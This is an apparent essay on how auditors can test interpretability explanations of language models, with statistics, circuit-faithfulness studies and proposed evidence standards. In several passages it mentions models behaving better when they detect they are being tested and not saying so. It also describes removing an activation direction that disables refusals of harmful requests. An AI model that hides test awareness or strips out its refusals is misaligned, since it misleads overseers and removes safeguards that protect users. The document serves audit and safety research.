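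This is a good reason to distrust short explanations of large models, but also a reason not to insist on intuitive ones. A long explanation that only a computer can use could include exceptions that a person's summary would drop. For example, the refusal formula, with its four hundred numbers, may cover some requests that no sentence about "weapons" would.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units. Researchers find a pattern associated with, say, honesty and then strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used such methods to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. These methods don't require a neuron-by-neuron account, so Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept claims about a model's internals without fully understanding the mechanism.

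*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the related view that AI is a branch of engineering and should be guided by results rather than by something as vague as understanding. It accepts that some caution of this kind is reasonable, but adds that anyone who holds the view should hope somebody else is doing the analysis.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that a change to a model can be useful before researchers understand all its effects. Subtracting one pattern of activations from another made the tests usable again, whatever the subtracted pattern represented. But if the change also made the model less cautious in general, the new results would overstate how badly it behaves with real users. If it made the model more obliging, they would understate it. To check for these side effects, researchers would have to learn what else in the model depends on that pattern.

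## How an auditor can test an explanation that nobody finds intuitive

An auditor who learns nothing from reading the refusal formula can still find out where it fails. The auditor should start with ordinary tests of the model's behaviour, because looking inside a model takes a lot of work and is only worth doing if it reveals something those tests would miss.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor sends the model 3,000 dangerous requests, chosen independently from the kind that users send, and the model refuses every one. If it really failed on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be

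(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be just under 5 percent. An auditor who runs 3,000 such tests and finds no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n.

That limit still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. It also applies only to the kind of request the auditor sampled, so the model could still fail on every photograph of a handwritten request. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 basic ones, the auditor may have little more than 30 independent tests, which would raise the limit to nearly 10 percent. More tests won't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

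### What the formula has to predict

The developer's formula was right on 99 percent of ten thousand requests, but that figure means little unless we know how often the model refused. If it refused 1 percent of them, a rule that always predicts an answer would also be right 99 percent of the time. Likewise, a formula that predicts a refusal for all 3,000 dangerous requests does no better on those requests than the sentence "it always refuses".

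The formula adds something only if it can identify failures in advance. Suppose the model fails on 500 dangerous requests in a million. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no failures about 22 percent of the time. The developer runs the formula on a million stored requests and selects the 1,000 that look most likely to fail. The model has to read every request, but nobody has to judge its replies. If 400 of the selected requests fail when the auditor tries them, the formula is useful, since 1,000 random requests would contain 0.5 failures on average.

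About 100 failures would remain among the other 999,000 requests. To confirm a rate that low, the auditor would need to test about 30,000 requests that the formula had passed and find no failures.

The auditor should also give the same task to a behavioural predictor, such as a classifier that sees only the text of each request and learns from the model's past replies. If the predictor finds 390 of the failures, the activations have added almost nothing. The formula would still be good at flagging failures, but its success would not support a claim about the model's internals.

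A text classifier, however, can't predict what happens when someone overwrites an activation. Suppose the developer predicts that lowering one of the four hundred numbers by a given amount will turn 80 percent of refusals about weapons into answers and leave refusals about medicine unchanged. Ordinary tests provide no information about this effect, so a correct prediction would be evidence for the explanation itself.

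### Seven tests

None of these tests requires anyone to find the explanation intuitive:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed before anyone sees the data | Adjusting the explanation to fit the results | A wrong explanation that predicts the same results |
| Interventions that the explanation's authors did not choose | Success that depends on convenient changes | Responses to changes nobody tried |
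| Unfamiliar inputs | A pattern that holds only for inputs like the original ones | Inputs that are unfamiliar in some other way |
| Null models | A method that reports a mechanism where none exists | Mistakes that arise only in trained networks |
| Rival explanations and a plain behavioural predictor | Credit for results that other accounts predict equally well | Rivals nobody has thought of |
| A stated size for the unexplained remainder | The impression that the explanation is complete | Whether the remainder includes the dangerous cases |
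| Repetition on retrained networks | A general claim that rests on one training run | Whether the explanation of one particular network is right |

Someone other than the developer should choose the interventions, because a part can matter to a behaviour without doing what the explanation claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. Suddenly silencing the region also upsets other regions that depend on it, so the disruption doesn't isolate what the region itself does. In language models, too, later parts can partly make up for an attention head that researchers have removed. Hu and colleagues therefore want an explanation to predict which intermediate quantities an intervention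 will change and which it won't.

Varying the strength of an intervention gives an explanation more chances to fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 Small that swaps the contributions of two attention heads at seven strengths, from a quarter to four times the normal swap. The test used 300 pairs of sentences at each strength. Earlier researchers had assigned the heads their roles, so nobody could adjust the roles to suit the results.

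A brain scan of a dead salmon shows why auditors need null models. In 2009, researchers put the fish in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. A simple check is to run the same analysis on 20 random networks. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. But random networks are easy to beat, so a partly trained version of the same model provides a harder test.

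The same paper recommends that researchers report how much error remains with the best explanation of the kind they allow. For the refusal formula, that error is the 100 requests in ten thousand that it got wrong, and the auditor should read them. If they include most of the dangerous requests that the model answered, the formula's 99 percent accuracy is worthless for a safety decision.

### One circuit, many scores

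Researchers have tested the circuit for **indirect object identification** in GPT-2 Small more than any other circuit in a language model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model usually prefers "Mary". Tests of this circuit show how much a score can depend on the method.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this with 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads copy a name to the output, for example, and others suppress the name that occurs twice. They tested whether the circuit behaves like the full model (faithfulness), leaves nothing out (completeness) and has only necessary parts (minimality). The results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it, which they acknowledged.

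For faithfulness, they replaced each head outside the circuit with its average activation over similar sentences with three different names. They then measured how much of the model's preference survived:

share recovered = (average lead of the right name with the circuit) / (average lead in the full model)

The answer was 87 percent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that other reasonable choices give very different answers:

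- Cutting individual connections instead of replacing whole heads raised the score.
- Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered it.
- Replacing activations at every word, and not only where the circuit allows it, lowered it too.

Some combinations scored below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The version closest to the original claim had a median well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit put the right name further ahead than the full model did.

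The score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model gives the right name a lead of 4 points in one sentence and 1 in another, while the circuit alone gives leads of 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives a perfect score of 100 percent, even though the circuit's lead is off by a point in both sentences. Computing each sentence's percentage first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

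An auditor can test a circuit by setting the activations outside it to zero or by replacing them with their average. Setting them to zero destroys even the information that all the test sentences share, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with their average preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Because the two scores measure different things, a gap between them doesn't show that either method is the correct one. The auditor has to decide which to measure before seeing either score.

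Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with formal tests. The three strictest tests checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other, whether removing the circuit left no trace of the model's ability, and whether every connection was necessary. Circuits that programmers had built into a network by hand passed all three, but the GPT-2 circuit failed them all. Removing about 20 percent of its connections had little effect. It was still much more faithful than random circuits, even ones containing up to 90 percent of the model.

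The first two tests assume a circuit succeeds unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass simply because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. They also found that, with one way of replacing activations, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone, which makes no sense if damage is supposed to measure importance.

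### Causal scrubbing

A stricter approach is to test everything that an explanation implies is irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap between inputs without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers then make all those swaps at random and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

Suppose an explanation claims that one head carries only the identity of the repeated name. Replacing the head's activation for the sentence about Mary and John with its activation for any other sentence in which "John" occurs twice should then preserve the model's preference for "Mary", even if the shop, the drink and the other name differ. If the preference disappears, the head was carrying something else that mattered. Scrubbing checks that the output stays the same when it should, whereas the interchange interventions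 used in causal abstraction check for expected changes.

The method can't detect an explanation that claims too little. If someone claims that every activation matters, they permit no exchanges, so their explanation passes. A full test also follows every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the test impractical.

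### From comparing methods to certifying claims

Later researchers tried to standardise the scoring. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, and there sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), each method's circuits are scored across a range of sizes, so nobody can report only the size at which a circuit looks best.

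In that shared task, methods with non-linear components did much better at locating quantities. This may be real progress, but some of the improvement could come from the map itself, because a map that is flexible enough can match almost any algorithm to a network. A benchmark also ranks methods without showing that a particular circuit is right.

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who used the same tool on the same model, with different defensible settings, would file the same statement of the model's general logic. This question matters more to regulators because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document that logic.

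Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the task with the two names, and took every setting from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts are involved. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1 percent, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28.5 percent, placed it in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a statement should be acceptable for filing only if at least 80 percent of defensible analyses agree on it, or a higher percentage if the regulator is less tolerant.

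Requiring everyone to use the same score reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27.1 percent. The circuits shared few connections. Their median overlap was 4 percent by the usual measure, which divides the connections two circuits share by all the connections in either. Two circuits of 200 connections each would have that overlap if they shared 15.

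Mahale studied one model and one task, and some of the disagreement must arise because different settings answer to different questions, as Miller and colleagues would expect. The circuits were also more consistent than random ones of the same size. But the result is a good reason for an auditor to reject any statement about a circuit that doesn't specify the settings used.

Narrow claims can be much more reliable than broad ones. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test claims such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer in more than 90 percent of swaps". They register the claim and the number of interventions they expect to need, then run fresh interventions until the evidence is strong enough.

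In a simplified version of the test, the researchers compare a success rate of 98 percent with the 90 percent that would make the claim false. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The researchers accept the claim when the evidence reaches 20. With no failures, that takes 36 successes, and each failure cancels out about 19 successes. If the claim is false, the evidence has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20, so the researchers can check after each intervention and stop as soon as it does.

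The usual practice is to measure several candidate sets on a batch of prompts and believe the best result. This led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point. It happened 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The new method accepted no such claim in 3,600 trials. On seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 registered claims.

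GPT-2 Small and five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, almost always preferred the right name. At the 90 percent threshold, GPT-2 Small needed three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two. This is consistent with the 26 heads in the original circuit, because the three heads that deliver the answer at the last word need many others to work it out first. The difference between the networks shows that an explanation of one may not hold for a retrained copy, even when both behave alike.

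An auditor who reads that a circuit is "stable across seeds" should check whether the seeds varied the network's training or only the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs of its method on image-recognition tasks, but the runs differed only in the random choices made during the analysis.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) combines several of the tests. The study used 165 sentence patterns to find a small set of directions behind the choice of name, then tested the result on 27 new patterns with 40 new names, and on the original sentence templates. In three GPT-2 models, removing those directions lowered the score to between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Removing a random set of directions left a perfect score of 1, and removing the directions found by a standard statistical method left 0.70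 to 0.92. An auditor can tell from these scores that the directions matter without being able to picture them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence patterns use distinct circuits, so trying new names in an old pattern is a weak test.

### The same tests on refusals

He and colleagues also applied their method to refusals. In five models, they confirmed that removing a particular direction from the activations stops refusals of more than 90 percent of harmful requests. Each confirmation took only 120 to 200 fresh tests. Across 572 harmful requests, the models refused between 65 and 91 percent before the removal and at most 1.4 percent afterwards. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 percent of harmless requests.

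An auditor could accept this claim without knowing what the direction represents. But the claim shows only that refusals depend on the direction, not what the direction does or which requests will fail to activate it.

The number of experiments required is a further obstacle. Researchers need only one example to show that some set of heads is enough, but they have to rule out every smaller set to show that none of them is enough. This took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. The claim that no dangerous request will get through also covers every case, and nobody can list all the cases.

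### Which virtues are signs of truth?

When several explanations survive the tests, scientists often choose between them by qualities such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these qualities from the philosophy of science and call them **explanatory virtues**. By their definition, a virtue must make an explanation more likely to be true, so that merely being popular with researchers isn't enough. Their main ones are:

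- **accuracy**, how probable the explanation makes the data used to build it;
- **fruitfulness**, how probable it makes data that nobody had at the time;
- **precision**, how narrow its predictions are;
- **unification**, how well it connects observations that seemed separate;
- **simplicity**, which can mean few parts, a short description or a short program;
- **consistency**, freedom from contradiction;
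- **falsifiability**, whether it makes predictions that a test could refute;
- **being hard to vary**, so that no small change improves it;
- **lawfulness**, whether it appeals to general principles.

Fruitfulness is arguably the best evidence that an explanation is true, because the data had a real chance to refute it. Accuracy is weaker evidence, since a developer can adjust four hundred coefficients until they fit. An inconsistent explanation must be wrong, but a consistent one may be wrong too. Precision and falsifiability are not evidence by themselves, because a false claim can be very precise, but they make a successful prediction stronger evidence. For example, "refusals will fall from 80 to 5 percent" is a better test than "refusals will change".

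Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary helps stop a developer from excusing its errors by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this property by taking the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy and subtracting its complexity. Suppose the developer adds an exception to the formula that accounts for three of its errors and reduces surprise by 9 bits. If the exception takes 40 bits to write down, the formula has become worse by this measure. An auditor can do this calculation without understanding either version of the formula.

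Simplicity is harder to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is evidence of truth but admit that the field has no settled measure of it, and the three meanings can rank explanations differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also constructs a case in which two explanations are mirror images and equally simple, so simplicity cannot decide between them. Unification and lawfulness seem more useful for deciding what to investigate next. A model may well use unrelated mechanisms to refuse requests about weapons and about medicine, in which case an account that unifies them would be wrong.

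### Explanations that AI systems write and check

AI systems increasingly write explanations, and a fluent explanation can hide that the system never examined the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the GPT-2 circuit in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the heads as "canonical" and credits Anthropic with a discovery made by researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-5 had evidently read about the circuit. A better test would use one of the retrained networks that need only two heads, because reciting the published answer would give the wrong result.

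If another AI system checks the explanation, a human needs to understand what that system is checking, but not how it works. The explaining system can submit numerical predictions for interventions that the auditor chooses, and a short conventional program can compare them with the measured results, so persuasive prose can't influence the outcome. The auditor then has to understand the program, the choice of interventions and what counts as a success. Mahale similarly used a fixed program to turn circuits into statements, because a language model would have added variation of its own.

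Some judgements, such as whether a description of a feature fits a passage, are too vague for a short program to check. The auditor can test whatever checker is used instead by planting explanations known to be false. If the checker rejects all 60 planted explanations, it misses fewer than about 5 percent of such errors, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 requests. This result covers only errors like the planted ones. Where possible, the checker should come from a different model than the explainer, because two copies of one model may share a mistake.

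### Internal evidence before a release

Developers already use internal evidence when they audit models before release, and the convincing cases tend to have support from outside the activations. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the training data supported the explanation of the model's Russian replies, but the claims that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so had no such outside support.

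A developer who reports such evidence in a **system card**, the document that accompanies a new model, should therefore state what record could have contradicted each claim and how many leads were not confirmed. Three confirmed readings out of four would be impressive, but three out of four hundred would mean that the readings were mostly noise.

### How much evidence for which use

The levels below are a proposal, not an established standard. They depend on what happens if the explanation is wrong.

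| Use | Evidence needed first | What to keep in place |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An intervention that has the predicted effect, and a fix that works on new examples | The usual tests for side effects |
| Monitoring | Better detection of failures than a text-only predictor, with the threshold fixed in advance and the rate of missed failures measured | Random checks of requests that raise no alarm, and a new evaluation after every retraining |
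| Release decision | All seven tests, run by people independent of the developer, with correct predictions on kinds of input not used to build the explanation | Limits on use to the kinds of input tested, and safeguards that still work if the explanation is false |

For a release decision, the rival explanations that survive must also agree on whether the model is safe to release. Retraining a large commercial model for an audit would cost too much, so the auditor may have to repeat the analysis on earlier snapshots or smaller models from the same family and accept weaker evidence. Nobody has yet published an explanation of a large language model's refusals that would reach this level. Until someone does, an auditor can use internal evidence as a reason to stop a release, but must rely mainly on behavioural tests and safeguards outside the model to justify allowing one.
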